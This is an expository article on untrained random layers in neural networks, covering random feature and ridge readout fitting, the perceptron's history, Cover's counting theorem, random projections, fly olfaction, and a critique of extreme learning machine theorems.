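# Random Projections and Random Fixed Features in Neural Networks: When Untrained Random Layers Help

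## What a fixed random layer is

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a computer tunes on known examples until the outputs come close to the right answers. The network computes in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Training normally adjusts all the layers, but a network can keep some at their random starting values and train only the rest, often just the final linear layer. The perceptron of 1958, one of the first neural networks, already worked this way, and researchers still build such models for forecasting, classifying time series and solving differential equations.

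The simplest version has one random layer, followed by a trained layer that turns its outputs into an answer (the readout):

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ s(wⱼ · x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to D

The input x is a list of d numbers, say the 784 pixel values of a small grey image. Hidden unit j has d weights wⱼ and one more number, its bias bⱼ. The unit multiplies each input by the matching weight, adds up the products and the bias, and applies a fixed activation function s to the total to produce one feature. A common choice for s is the ReLU, max(0, z), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The D units form the hidden layer, and the readout computes a weighted sum of their features with weights aⱼ.

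In an ordinary network, all of these numbers are trained by backpropagation. The computer runs examples through the network, measures the error at the output, and works backwards using the chain rule of calculus to find how a slight change in each weight would affect the error. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the process, often many thousands of times. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

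A random feature model draws every wⱼ and bⱼ at random once, and training changes only the aⱼ. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) defines it as a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random initialization, and *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes it in nearly the same words. *Random Feature Methods in Machine Learning* (2021), a reading list by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, includes the "random vector functional-link net" of Pao, Park and Sobajic (1994) as a very similar, possibly identical, idea.

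### Fitting the readout

Rahimi and Recht (2008), in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, give a procedure that takes a few lines of MATLAB. For n training examples and squared error it comes to this:

1. Draw W, the D × d matrix whose rows are the wⱼ, and the D biases, from a distribution fixed in advance.
2. Compute the feature matrix H. It has one row per example and one column per hidden unit, and its entry in row i, column j is s(wⱼ · xᵢ + bⱼ).
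3. Solve a = (HᵀH + kI)⁻¹Hᵀy, where y lists the n right answers, I is the identity matrix and k is a positive number, the penalty.

The third step is ridge regression, which minimizes ‖Ha − y‖² + k‖a‖², the total squared error plus a penalty for large readout weights. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives (HᵀH + kI)a = Hᵀy, a system of D linear equations. The penalty also guarantees a unique solution. *Echo* (2026), a paper on an associative memory that solves the same problem, gives a short proof. For any nonzero vector u, uᵀ(HᵀH + kI)u equals ‖Hu‖² + k‖u‖², which is at least k‖u‖² and therefore positive, so the matrix is invertible. The inverse in the formula is only notation, and Frogner, in *Regularized Least Squares*, advises against computing it. Software should instead use Cholesky factorization, which splits the matrix into a triangular matrix times its transpose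 and then solves two triangular systems.

Suppose the training set has three examples, x = −1, 0, 1, with targets |x| = 1, 0, 1, and the layer has two ReLU units without biases, with random weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −2. The first feature takes the values 0, 0, 0.5 on the three examples and the second takes 2, 0, 0. Then HᵀH is diagonal with entries 0.25 and 4, and Hᵀy = (0.5, 2). As k approaches zero, a approaches (2, 0.5), which reproduces |x| exactly on these examples. With k = 0.25, a = (1, 0.47), and the output falls to 0.5 at x = 1 but only to 0.94 at x = −1, because the penalty shrinks the contribution of the unit with the smaller random weight much more. If both random weights had been positive, both features would be zero at x = −1, and no readout could have fit that example.

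Alpaydin (2025) points out in *Half-Layered Neural Networks* that the size of the random weights has to suit the scale and number of the inputs. Otherwise a sigmoid unit (an S-shaped activation) operates on the flat part of its curve, or a ReLU unit outputs only zeros. Rahimi and Recht had less trouble with this than they expected. After they shifted and rescaled each input coordinate to mean zero and variance one, the same sampling distribution worked for all their datasets.

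The same formula works for classification. Tu, Roelofs and colleagues (2016), in *Large Scale Kernel Learning using Block Coordinate Descent*, give each class its own column of targets, 1 for members of the class and −1 for everything else, and solve for all the columns together. Rahimi and Recht saw no substantial difference in quality when they replaced squared error with the hinge loss, a standard classification loss, which was 2 to 10 times slower.

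The penalty k is the only number left to tune, and it matters most when D is close to n. H is then nearly square, the equations become very sensitive to noise, and Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that the error on new data peaks. The usual remedy is to try several values of k on held-out examples, as *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) does for the random feature model it compares with fully trained networks. Because HᵀH doesn't depend on k, Tu and colleagues compute it once and solve for many penalties with about as much computation as for one.

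### Convex and non-convex training

An error function is convex if the error halfway between any two settings of the weights is never larger than the average of the errors at those two settings. The ridge objective is a quadratic bowl in a, so it is convex and has one lowest point. The solver computes that point directly, without a learning rate, starting guess or stopping rule, so the same H and k give the same readout.

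Training W as well makes the loss non-convex, as the toy model shows. Swapping its two hidden units, together with their readout weights, leaves the function unchanged, so both settings fit perfectly. Halfway between them, both units have w = −0.75 and a = 1.25, and the model outputs 1.875 at x = −1 and 0 at x = 1, where both answers should be 1. A convex loss cannot be higher at a point between two perfect settings. Every hidden layer has this swapping symmetry.

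*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) proves that even for very simple ReLU networks, with 6 to 20 hidden units, the error surface contains local minima that are not global, and a training run that lands in one is stuck. However, *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) shows that adding one or two units turns whole families of these minima into saddles, points from which the error can still decrease. Misiakiewicz and Montanari also note that in practice gradient descent gets real networks close to the global optimum. The favoured explanation, which they call "essentially conjectural", is that such networks have more weights than examples. The benefits of convexity are therefore more speed and predictability than avoiding bad minima. Convexity also guarantees only the best readout for the randomly generated W, and that W may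 be a poor one.

### What the fit costs

A direct solution takes about nD² + D³ operations, ignoring constant factors (Rosasco, 2018, *Regularized Least Squares*). The nD² term comes from computing HᵀH, which has D² entries, each a sum of n products. The D³ term comes from solving the D equations.

The matrix H has nD entries, but a program doesn't need to store it. HᵀH and Hᵀy are both sums with one term per example, so the program can compute one example's features, add their contribution to both sums and discard them. This leaves about D² numbers in memory. *Closed-Form Feedback-Free Learning with Forward Projection* (O'Shea and Rajendran, 2025) uses this method to fit each layer of a network in a single pass over the data, with memory that doesn't grow with n.

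For a million examples, at 8 bytes a number:

| | D = 10,000 | D = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Forming HᵀH (nD² operations) | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Solving the equations (D³ operations) | 10¹² | 8 × 10¹² |
| Storing HᵀH (D² numbers) | 10⁸, or 0.8 GB | 4 × 10⁸, or 3.2 GB |
| Storing H, for comparison (nD numbers) | 10¹⁰, or 80 GB | 2 × 10¹⁰, or 160 GB |

A processor that sustains 10¹² operations a second would need about 100 seconds for the smaller model and just under seven minutes for the larger. Doubling the features quadruples the nD² term and multiplies the D³ term by eight, though the nD² term is still larger by a factor of n/D. Doubling the examples only roughly doubles the total. If D exceeds n, the solver can use an algebraic identity to work with the n × n matrix HHᵀ instead, which takes about n²D + n³ operations.

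Rathore, Frangella and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Enabled Large-Scale Optimization Using Randomized Linear Algebra*, put the practical limit for direct solvers at around 10⁴ unknowns. That is cautious by the count above, since 20,000 features fit easily on a laptop, but in their own tests the direct method failed at 65,536 unknowns on a GPU with 141 GB of memory. Beyond that point people use iterative solvers, which approach the same answer in steps. Tu and colleagues fitted 200,000 random features to 2.25 million speech examples, where HᵀH would have taken 320 GB. They solved for 6,144 features at a time while holding the others fixed, on a cluster of 128 machines. *Bernstein-Schur Kernels* (2026) describes a readout that learns by small gradient steps over 10.5 million examples and rebuilds the features for each batch. Memory stayed at 8.5 GB. This method needs a learning rate again, although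 the underlying problem is still convex.

### Projection, expansion, starting weights and frozen weights

Four different things get mixed up in this subject.

| | Source of the weights | Nonlinearity | Do they change on the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection | random draw | no | no |
| Random expansion | random draw | yes | no |
| Random starting weights | random draw | yes | yes |
| Frozen pretrained weights | earlier training | yes | no |

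A random projection only multiplies the input by a random matrix, usually to make the input shorter. *Random Projections* (Lopez-Paz and Duvenaud, 2013) gives the example of reducing 40,500 numbers to 1,000 while keeping every squared distance between points within a factor of 1 ± ε, a guarantee known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. This saves computation, but a linear readout of the result is still a linear function of the original input, because a · (Wx) = (Wᵀa) · x. A random expansion applies a nonlinearity and has more outputs than inputs. This let the toy model turn one input into two features and produce |x|, which no linear function of x can do. For the same reason, an expansion can make two classes linearly separable, meaning that a single flat boundary can divide them, when they weren't before.

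Nearly every network starts with random weights, so an ordinary two-layer network and a random feature model can be identical before training. *A Comparative Analysis of the Optimization and Generalization Property* (2019) compares the two by fixing the random feature model's hidden layer at the trained network's initial values, so any difference in the outcome comes from training W. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) uses the fixed random layer as a stand-in for the randomness of initialization.

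Frozen pretrained weights also stay fixed, and the same readout formula applies to them, but they contain what the network learned from earlier data. Calling a layer "frozen" therefore doesn't specify whether it is random.

Some designs are borderline cases. In its comparison, *Analysis of a Two-Layer Neural Network via Displacement Convexity* (2019) counts hidden weights copied from randomly picked training inputs as random features, because the labels didn't influence them. Alpaydin's "half" units keep their random weights, but each has a trained scale and offset inside the activation function, so the training problem is no longer convex. With 1,024 such units and 12,298 trained weights, his network reached 95.2% on handwritten digits, against 94.4% for a fully trained network with 16 hidden units and 12,730 weights. That's a good result for a mostly random network, but it doesn't measure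 the performance of a pure random feature model.

### What not training W gains and loses

Rahimi and Recht measured the benefits and drawbacks of leaving W fixed by comparing randomly drawn rules with AdaBoost, which adds simple yes/no rules one at a time and searches carefully for each. On three classification datasets, the random version needed more rules to reach similar accuracy. It was still one to three orders of magnitude faster at a given error rate, because drawing a rule takes almost no computation.

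Their theorem shows that the gap between the fitted model and the best function in a certain class shrinks like 1/√n + 1/√D, for n training examples and D random features. Halving the second term takes four times as many features, and so sixteen times the computation to form HᵀH. The class excludes functions that put large weight on units the generator seldom draws, so the guarantee is of little use for them. Their paper opens with an old AI joke in which Sussman, a novice, has wired a neural net at random so that it will have no preconceptions about tic-tac-toe, and Minsky responds by shutting his eyes so that the room will be empty. The joke applies here because a network with random weights still favors some functions over others.

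A fixed random layer does no feature learning, meaning that training does not adjust its weights to make its features fit the task. O'Shea and Rajendran tested random features on medical image tasks with as few as five training examples per class. With the fewest examples, they did about as well as backpropagation, partly because convolutional layers with nothing to train cannot overfit. With more examples, random features improved only slightly.

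## The 1958 perceptron and how a random layer separates data

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the perceptron as a model of how a brain could learn. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he assumed that the important networks of a nervous system are largely random at birth and differ from one animal to the next, so he needed a way of learning that didn't depend on exact wiring.

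### Rosenblatt's random layer

His design has three kinds of unit. Sensory units form a "retina", and each is on or off depending on the light it receives. Each association unit takes input from a few sensory units at random positions. It adds one for every lit excitatory input, subtracts one for every lit inhibitory input, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Response units add up the signals from the association units. The association units are thus a random layer whose activation function is a step from 0 to 1. Training changes only the "value" of each association unit, the strength of the signal it sends when it fires, so the values are the readout weights.

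Even when the wiring is random, the designer chooses how many excitatory and inhibitory inputs each unit receives. With five of each and a threshold of 2, Rosenblatt's formula predicts that 11% of units fire when a fifth of the retina is lit and 17% when half is lit. With ten excitatory inputs, no inhibitory ones and the same threshold, it predicts 62% and 99%. The balanced wiring keeps activity fairly steady across patterns of different sizes, which Rosenblatt considered important.

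*Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes the machine that Rosenblatt's laboratory built. It had 400 light sensors in a 20 × 20 grid at the back of a camera, 512 association units and 8 response units. Each adjustable weight was the position of a variable resistor, which a small motor turned at about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute. Operators wired the sensors to the association units by hand, following a list of connections that a pseudo-random program generated on an IBM 704 computer. The program needed a starting number, usually 1, and the manual suggests changing it to get a different wiring. Wiring mistakes didn't matter much, since they would be random too. The random layer expanded the input only slightly, from 400 values to 512 features.

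In Rosenblatt's simplest learning rule, the experimenter shows a pattern and forces the correct response. Feedback silences the association units that belong to other responses, and the value of each unit still active rises by one. After training, a unit's value is the number of training patterns of its class that made it fire. For a new pattern, each response adds up the values of its active units. This total is the number of active units the new pattern shares with each training pattern of the class, summed over those patterns. The machine chooses the response with the larger total or, in a better version, the larger average.

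Rosenblatt analysed this machine on two kinds of data. In what he called an ideal environment, the patterns are random scatters of lit points and the experimenter assigns them to responses arbitrarily, for example the first 500 to one response and the next 500 to the other. The perceptron recalls these pairings better than chance, but its accuracy falls toward chance as the list grows. On new patterns it does no better than chance, however many it has already learned. In a differentiated environment, each response goes with a class of similar patterns, such as squares or circles. Accuracy on new patterns then approaches the same limit as accuracy on old ones, and adding association units brings that limit arbitrarily close to 100%. He expected negligible errors for squares and circles with a few thousand units.

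This works only if the random layer responds similarly to patterns from the same class. Let Pₐ be the probability that a unit fires for a given pattern, and P_c the probability that a unit that fires for one pattern also fires for another. Rosenblatt required P_c to be above Pₐ for two patterns from the same class and below Pₐ for two patterns from different classes. The product Pₐ × P_c is the share of units that fire for both patterns, which equals the inner product of their feature vectors divided by the number of units. In later terminology, this is a kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs.

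The Mark I also allowed error correction. In modern notation, the rule replaces the readout weights a with a + y h(x) only after a mistake, where h(x) is the input's feature vector and y = ±1 is the correct label. If some setting of the readout classifies all the examples correctly, the rule finds one after finitely many mistakes. Huang (2015), in *What are Extreme Learning Machines?*, a contribution to a dispute over who invented the method, counts Rosenblatt's work among a few early attempts at random hidden units.

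### XOR with two random units

The XOR problem is to separate the like-signed points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from the mixed-sign points (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear readout of the raw coordinates can solve it. For any linear function f with a constant term, f(1, 1) + f(−1, −1) equals f(1, −1) + f(−1, 1), because the other terms cancel and each sum is twice the constant. So f cannot be above a threshold at both like-signed points and below it at both mixed-sign points, since that would make the first sum larger.

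Two ReLU units with weights (0.8, 0.5) and (−0.6, −0.9) remove the obstacle:

| Point | Kind | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | like-signed | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| (−1, −1) | like-signed | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, −1) | mixed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| (−1, 1) | mixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both readout weights are 1, and a threshold of 1 separates the two kinds. This separation depends on the ReLU, because without it unit 1 would output −1.3 at (−1, −1), cancelling its contribution at (1, 1).

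If these four weights are drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, with no biases, a suitable readout exists in only about 20% of draws. A third unit raises this to 94%. A unit's total at one point is the negative of its total at the opposite point, so each unit outputs zero at exactly two of the four points, one where the inputs have the same sign and one where they differ. Apart from cases with probability zero, three or more units fail only when they all output zero at the same two points, because the readout then can't tell those points apart. Each unit is equally likely to output zero at any of four pairs, so for D ≥ 3 units the probability of failure is 4 × (1/4)ᴰ, or 1 in 16 for three units and about 1 in 260,000 for ten.

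### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT (1969) studied machines with a hidden layer. Their perceptron is a fixed set of yes/no functions of the image, followed by a weighted vote with adjustable weights and threshold. As Liu (2023) points out in *Reading Perceptrons*, the training they analyse also adjusts only the output unit. In the common account, which Huang repeats, they stopped neural network research by showing that a perceptron cannot compute XOR, but that result holds for a network without a hidden layer.

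Their theorems limit the inputs each hidden unit can take. One shows that if each unit's inputs all lie within a circle of fixed diameter, no weighted vote of the units can determine whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. The proof uses a figure much longer than the circle, with two possible shapes at its left end and two at its right. Changing either end alone turns the disconnected figure into a connected one, while changing both leaves it disconnected. No unit receives input from both ends, so the vote is the sum of a left part, a right part and a part that never changes. If each change alone lifts the vote above the threshold, both together lift it higher still, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure with both ends changed as connected. This is the XOR argument again, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two coordinates.

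Other theorems limit the number of inputs per unit but let those inputs come from anywhere on the retina. Computing parity, which means deciding whether the number of lit points is odd, requires at least one unit connected to every point. XOR is parity for two points. When all 512 association units of the Mark I were in use, each could have at most 15 excitatory and 15 inhibitory inputs, so no setting of the values could have computed parity on the machine's 400 sensors. Adding more units of the same kind wouldn't have helped. According to Liu's summary, the number of inputs per unit needed for connectedness grows at least in proportion to the cube root of the number of points on the retina. Minsky and Papert put the requirement at many hundreds of inputs for a 100 × 100 grid whose edges wrap around.

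These results don't rule out hidden units that connect to the whole image. Minsky and Papert called machines with such units Gamba perceptrons, after the physicist Augusto Gamba, whose machine passed an image through random masks and switched a detector on if enough light got through. Each hidden unit is a threshold on a weighted sum of all the inputs, as in the random feature models of the previous section. A Gamba perceptron can compute parity on 400 points with 400 units. Unit k fires if at least k points are lit, and the readout weights alternate between +1 and −1, so the total is 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. With enough units, a Gamba perceptron can compute any classification. A unit fires for only one pattern if it has weight +1 on that pattern's lit points, −1 on all the others, and a threshold equal to the number of lit points. With one such unit per pattern, the readout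 can give each pattern any label. This can take up to 2⁴⁰⁰ units for a 400-point retina.

In both constructions, somebody chose the weights. For random units with many inputs, Minsky and Papert had an argument but no theorem. They wrote that there are so many possible functions of hundreds of points that a random set of modest size is unlikely to contain a useful combination. In a 1971 progress report, they admitted that virtually nothing was known about what Gamba machines could compute, and guessed that it wasn't much. Later results partly support their doubt, since some simple functions need exponentially many random features. Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* reproduces Papert's own account of how readers mistakenly took the book as proof that neural nets were dead.

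### Counting the labellings a readout can fit

XOR is one of 16 ways of giving two labels to four points. In 1965 Thomas Cover, an engineer at Stanford, worked out how many of the possible labellings a hyperplane can produce. For N points in D dimensions, and hyperplanes through the origin, the number is

C(N, D) = 2 × Σₖ binom(N − 1, k), with k running from 0 to D − 1.

The points must be in general position, meaning that every set of D or fewer points is linearly independent. An adjustable threshold adds one to D, because it acts as the weight of a feature that always equals 1. Four points in the plane with a threshold therefore have D = 3, and C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The other two of the 16 possible labellings are XOR and its complement.

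The formula follows from adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the first N points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to contain a given point removes one dimension, so C(N, D − 1) labellings extend in both ways. Hence C(N + 1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D − 1). In the example, C(4, 3) = C(3, 3) + C(3, 2) = 8 + 6 = 14.

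Dividing by 2ᴺ gives the chance that a random labelling is separable, which is the chance of at most D − 1 heads in N − 1 coin flips. If N is no larger than D, the chance is 1. If N = 2D, there are 2D − 1 flips, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up at most D − 1 times, and by symmetry the chance is one half. For large D, the chance falls sharply around N = 2D. With 1,000 features, all but about one in a million random labellings of 1,800 points are separable, but only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200 points are.

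In a random feature model, D is the number of hidden units, which can be chosen freely, so widening the random layer helps. By this count, 512 association units feeding a single response could learn arbitrary labels for about 1,000 patterns, provided that the features are in general position. Random ReLU or step units can break that condition, as they did in the failed XOR draws. Exact regression generally needs D to be at least N, because the readout has to produce N arbitrary real numbers rather than only the right signs.

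### Random projections keep distances

Cover's count doesn't go up if the extra dimensions come from a random projection, because a linear readout of the projection is still linear in the original input. Projections are useful for shortening inputs instead, and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives the length they can safely reach. For n points, a distortion e between 0 and 1, and any number of output dimensions k that is at least

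4 ln n / (e²/2 − e³/3),

there is a linear map to k dimensions that changes every squared distance between two of the points by a factor between 1 − e and 1 + e.

The proof draws the map at random. Let W have k rows of independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1/k, and let z be the difference between two of the points. Each coordinate of Wz is then Gaussian with variance ‖z‖²/k, so the ratio ‖Wz‖²/‖z‖² is an average of k independent squared standard Gaussians. Its mean is 1. By a standard tail bound, the probability that it exceeds 1 + e is at most exp(−(k/2)(e²/2 − e³/3)), and the same bound holds for the probability that it falls below 1 − e. With k as in the lemma, each of these probabilities is at most 1/n². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and two ways for each to fail, so the probability that any pair fails is at most 1 − 1/n, and a suitable map must exist. Doubling k brings the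 probability of failure below 1/n², so in practice one draw is enough.

For 10,000 points and e = 0.2, the bound is about 2,126 dimensions, or about 4,251 for the doubled version. It doesn't depend on the original dimension d. Images with a million pixels therefore shrink by a factor of several hundred. For the 784-pixel digit images used in many machine learning tests, the bound is larger than the input and so is useless. The bound covers the worst arrangement of points, and fewer dimensions are often enough for real data.

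A linear map that nearly preserves distances also nearly preserves a wide gap between two classes, so classes with such a gap usually stay linearly separable. No linear map can make inseparable data linearly separable. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of points along a line whose labels alternate. A linear map, with or without an added constant, takes the line either to another line, where the labels still alternate, or to a single point.

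### How wide a random ReLU network must be

Cover's theorem counts labellings of points in general position, regardless of where the points are or how wide the gap between the classes is. Dirksen and colleagues use the positions and the gap to work out how wide two random ReLU layers must be to make two classes linearly separable with high probability. The classes lie inside a ball of radius 1, with every point of one at least a distance δ from every point of the other. The layers have Gaussian weights and biases drawn uniformly between −λ and λ.

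Each first-layer unit corresponds to a random hyperplane in the input space and outputs zero on one side of it. The bias shifts the hyperplane away from the origin, which allows it to separate two points on the same ray from the origin. A hyperplane separates two points a distance δ apart with a probability of order δ/λ, so a layer whose width grows only with the logarithm of the number of points separates every opposite-class pair with many hyperplanes. For any negative point, the sum of the units that output zero there is zero at that point and positive at every positive point. Each negative point is now separable from the whole positive class, but different negative points may need different hyperplanes. Dirksen and colleagues compare the result to a planet with satellites.

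The second layer has to separate the satellites from the planet, so for each satellite it needs a unit that is active there and zero on the whole planet. The sum of these units is positive for every negative point and zero for every positive one, so a single hyperplane can separate the two classes. However, a random hyperplane rarely falls in the gap between a satellite and the planet, and the probability that it does decreases exponentially as the data get more complicated.

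For finite classes with N⁻ and N⁺ points and a permitted failure probability η, the first layer needs a width of order (λ/δ)⁸ log(2N⁻N⁺/η). The second layer needs a width proportional to θ, which is N⁺ raised to a power that grows as δ shrinks. The margin, the distance between the separating hyperplane and the nearest point, is proportional to 1/θ. These widths are too large for practical use. Halving δ multiplies the first layer's width by at least 256, and with δ = 0.1 the factor (λ/δ)⁸ is at least 10⁸ for any λ of 1 or more. Dirksen and colleagues note that other constructions memorize N points with roughly N neurons, and they expect that a better dependence on δ is possible.

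The more useful part of the paper is its measure of how complicated the data are, the Gaussian mean width. The mean width of a set is the average, over random Gaussian vectors g, of the largest value of g · x for x in the set, or roughly how far the set extends in a random direction. The logarithm of θ grows with the square of this width. For the whole d-dimensional ball, the mean width is about √d, so the second layer must be exponentially wide in d. For N separate points, it is at most about √(log N). For data on a moderate number of flat pieces of dimension m, it is about √m, so if 784-pixel images happened to lie on ten-dimensional pieces, the exponent would scale with something near 10 instead of 784. If the classes consist of small balls of radius r, the exponent also includes a term r²d, which stays moderate only if r is no more than about 1/√d, or 0.036 for 784 dimensions.

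### Separating the training data is not enough

The finite-set theorem holds for any labels, including random ones, and so does Cover's count when N is at most D. In that case a perfect fit to the training examples gives no information about the next example, because any other labels could have been fitted just as well. This is the situation in Rosenblatt's ideal environment, where the perceptron recalls old patterns better than chance but does no better than chance on new ones.

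A large margin gives some guarantee of good predictions on new data. Standard bounds on the error of a maximum-margin classifier shrink as the number of examples grows past (R/μ)², where μ is the margin and R is the radius of a ball that contains the features. In the theorem of Dirksen and colleagues, 1/μ is at least proportional to θ, so the number of examples these bounds require grows at least like θ². When the second layer has to be exponentially wide, the bounds also require exponentially many examples. The theorem therefore guarantees good predictions only for data with low mean width and well-separated classes.

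Rosenblatt's condition on shared units shows more directly why a random layer wide enough to memorize every training pattern can still fail on new ones. In the parity task, two patterns that differ in a single point always have opposite labels, yet they make nearly the same units fire. A readout that copies the label of the training pattern with the most similar active units will therefore tend to be wrong. Adding units doesn't help, because they only estimate the same similarity more precisely.

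### The fruit fly's sense of smell

Rosenblatt's random wiring has a fairly close counterpart in the fruit fly. Signals from the fly's odour receptors reach about 50 types of projection neuron, which pass them to about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain, a fortyfold expansion. Each Kenyon cell takes input from only about six or seven projection neurons, and a strong inhibitory neuron silences all but the most excited cells, so roughly 5% fire for any one odour. Learning happens mainly at the next stage, where dopamine adjusts the connections from Kenyon cells to a few dozen types of output neuron.

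Sparse firing limits interference between memories. About 100 of the 2,000 cells respond to an odour, and two unrelated odours would share only about 5 of them by chance, so changing the connections for one hardly affects the other. In *A Neural Algorithm for a Fundamental Computing Problem* (2017), Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha turned the circuit into a search method. They multiplied data by a sparse random matrix with many more rows than columns and kept only the largest 5% or so of the outputs as a tag. On standard image and text datasets, these tags found similar items more accurately than tags from a conventional dense random projection that used the same amount of arithmetic.

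The fly's wiring turned out not to be entirely random. Sophie Caron and colleagues (2013), in *Random Convergence of Olfactory Inputs in the Drosophila Mushroom Body*, traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells and found no pattern in how projection neurons were grouped on them. But a sample of that size could easily miss a modest bias, because there are nearly 16 million ways to choose six inputs from 50 types. Zhihao Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Structured Sampling of Olfactory Input by the Fly Mushroom Body*, mapped the connections from electron microscope images of a whole fly brain. They found that projection neurons that respond mostly to food odours connect to the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance, apparently because their branches lie close together. In simulations, the real wiring separated odours less well than purely random wiring, except when all the signals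 came through those food-related neurons.

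## Extreme learning machines

Rosenblatt's perceptron corrected its readout one example at a time. By the late 1980s, a computer could find the best readout in a single least-squares calculation, and several groups independently combined that calculation with a random layer. In 2004, three engineers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore introduced the same combination as the "extreme learning machine", and the name stuck. The full paper followed in 2006, and its theorems and benchmarks need checking.

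### Precursors

David Broomhead and David Lowe worked with radial basis functions in 1988. A radial basis unit has a centre c in the input space and responds to the distance between c and the input x, for example with exp(−b‖x − c‖²), where b sets how fast the response fades. Wang and Wan (2008), in *Comments on "The Extreme Learning Machine"*, credit Broomhead and Lowe with observing that the centres need training only if the network must be as small as possible. Otherwise, one can fix the centres, on a grid or at random, and solve for the readout by linear least squares. Lowe added in 1989 that it makes sense to take the centres from the training inputs.

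Wouter Schmidt, Martin Kraaijveld and Robert Duin did much the same in 1992 with sigmoid units. They drew the weights and biases at random and computed the readout by least squares, with one extra constant in the output:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ s(wⱼ · x + bⱼ) + a₀

Apart from a₀, this is the 2006 model. According to Huang, they tested it on three synthetic datasets and had no theory for it, and hardly anyone cited the paper before 2013.

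Yoh-Han Pao and his co-workers developed the random vector functional link network from 1992 onwards. It has direct links from the inputs to the output:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ s(wⱼ · x + bⱼ) + c · x

In the least-squares calculation, the direct links add d columns to the feature matrix H, one for each input coordinate. The readout can then fit any linear trend directly and use the random features for the rest. Without a penalty, such a network never fits its training data worse than a linear model, because setting every aⱼ to zero recovers the linear model. Wang and Wan list many applications from before 2006, including machine control, probability density estimation and time-series forecasting.

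### The algorithm of 2006

*Extreme learning machine* (Huang, Zhu and Siew, 2006) gives a three-step algorithm. The first two steps draw the weights and biases at random and compute the feature matrix H, as in Rahimi and Recht's ridge regression procedure. The third computes the readout a = H⁺y, where H⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of H.

The pseudoinverse H⁺ is a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix, square or not. The readout H⁺y has the smallest squared error on the training data and, if several readouts tie, the smallest norm ‖a‖. It is also the limit of the ridge regression solution as the penalty k goes to zero. *Extreme Learning Machine for Regression and Multiclass Classification* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) adds the penalty because it makes the solution more stable.

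Huang, Zhu and Siew emphasized the small norm of the readout weights. They cited Peter Bartlett's 1998 theory that a network with a small training error and small weights tends to do well on new data. But the pseudoinverse minimizes the norm only among readouts that tie for the lowest squared training error. If there are fewer units than examples and the columns of H are linearly independent, there is only one such readout, and nothing keeps its weights small. All their experiments had fewer units than examples, so a penalty on large weights would have been a better way to keep the norm small.

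### Can n random units fit n points exactly?

Their Theorem 2.1 covers networks with as many hidden units as training examples, D = n. If the activation function is infinitely differentiable, the n examples are distinct, and the weights and biases are drawn from any continuous probability distribution, then with probability one the square matrix H is invertible and the readout fits all n examples with zero error.

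The theorem's requirement that the activation be infinitely differentiable does not rule out constant functions. If s(z) = 1 for every z, then every entry of H is 1, the matrix has rank one, and the network gives the same output for every input. Perfilieva, Madrid and colleagues pointed this out in *A Critical Analysis of the Theoretical Framework of the Extreme Learning Machine* (2024), eighteen years after the theorem appeared. Excluding constants isn't enough, because every polynomial activation also fails. For example, if s(z) = z² and there is a single input x, each feature is (wx + b)² = w²x² + 2wbx + b², a combination of x², x and 1. H then has rank at most three, however many units there are, so the network cannot fit arbitrary targets at four distinct points.

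Excluding polynomials isn't enough to guarantee that H is invertible either. Let s(z) be exp(−1/z) for positive z and, like a ReLU, zero otherwise. This function is infinitely differentiable, even at zero. With Gaussian weights and biases, a unit has some chance of outputting zero on all n examples. In that case, its column in H is zero and H isn't invertible.

The theorem does hold if s is analytic and not a polynomial. A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals its Taylor series around that point. If s is analytic, the determinant of H is an analytic function of all the random numbers, and such a function is zero either everywhere or with probability zero. If the inputs are distinct, the determinant can be zero everywhere only if s is a polynomial. The sigmoid meets the condition, so the theorem holds for the activation function that Huang, Zhu and Siew used.

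Their proof is wrong even where the result is right. They fix one unit's weights and vary its bias, so that the unit's column of H traces a curve in n-dimensional space. If the curve stayed inside a smaller flat subspace, some linear relation between the n outputs would hold for every bias. Differentiating that relation repeatedly gives infinitely many equations for only n − 1 unknown coefficients. These equations can all be consistent, so they don't produce the contradiction the proof relies on. With the exponential function, one of their suitable activations, changing the bias multiplies the whole column by one number, so the curve stays on a straight line. Exponential units do give an invertible H, but only because their weights differ as well as their biases.

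Theorem 2.2 is about using fewer units (D) than examples (n). It states that some D ≤ n achieves any permitted error. The whole proof is the remark that one could take D = n, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a smaller network to work.

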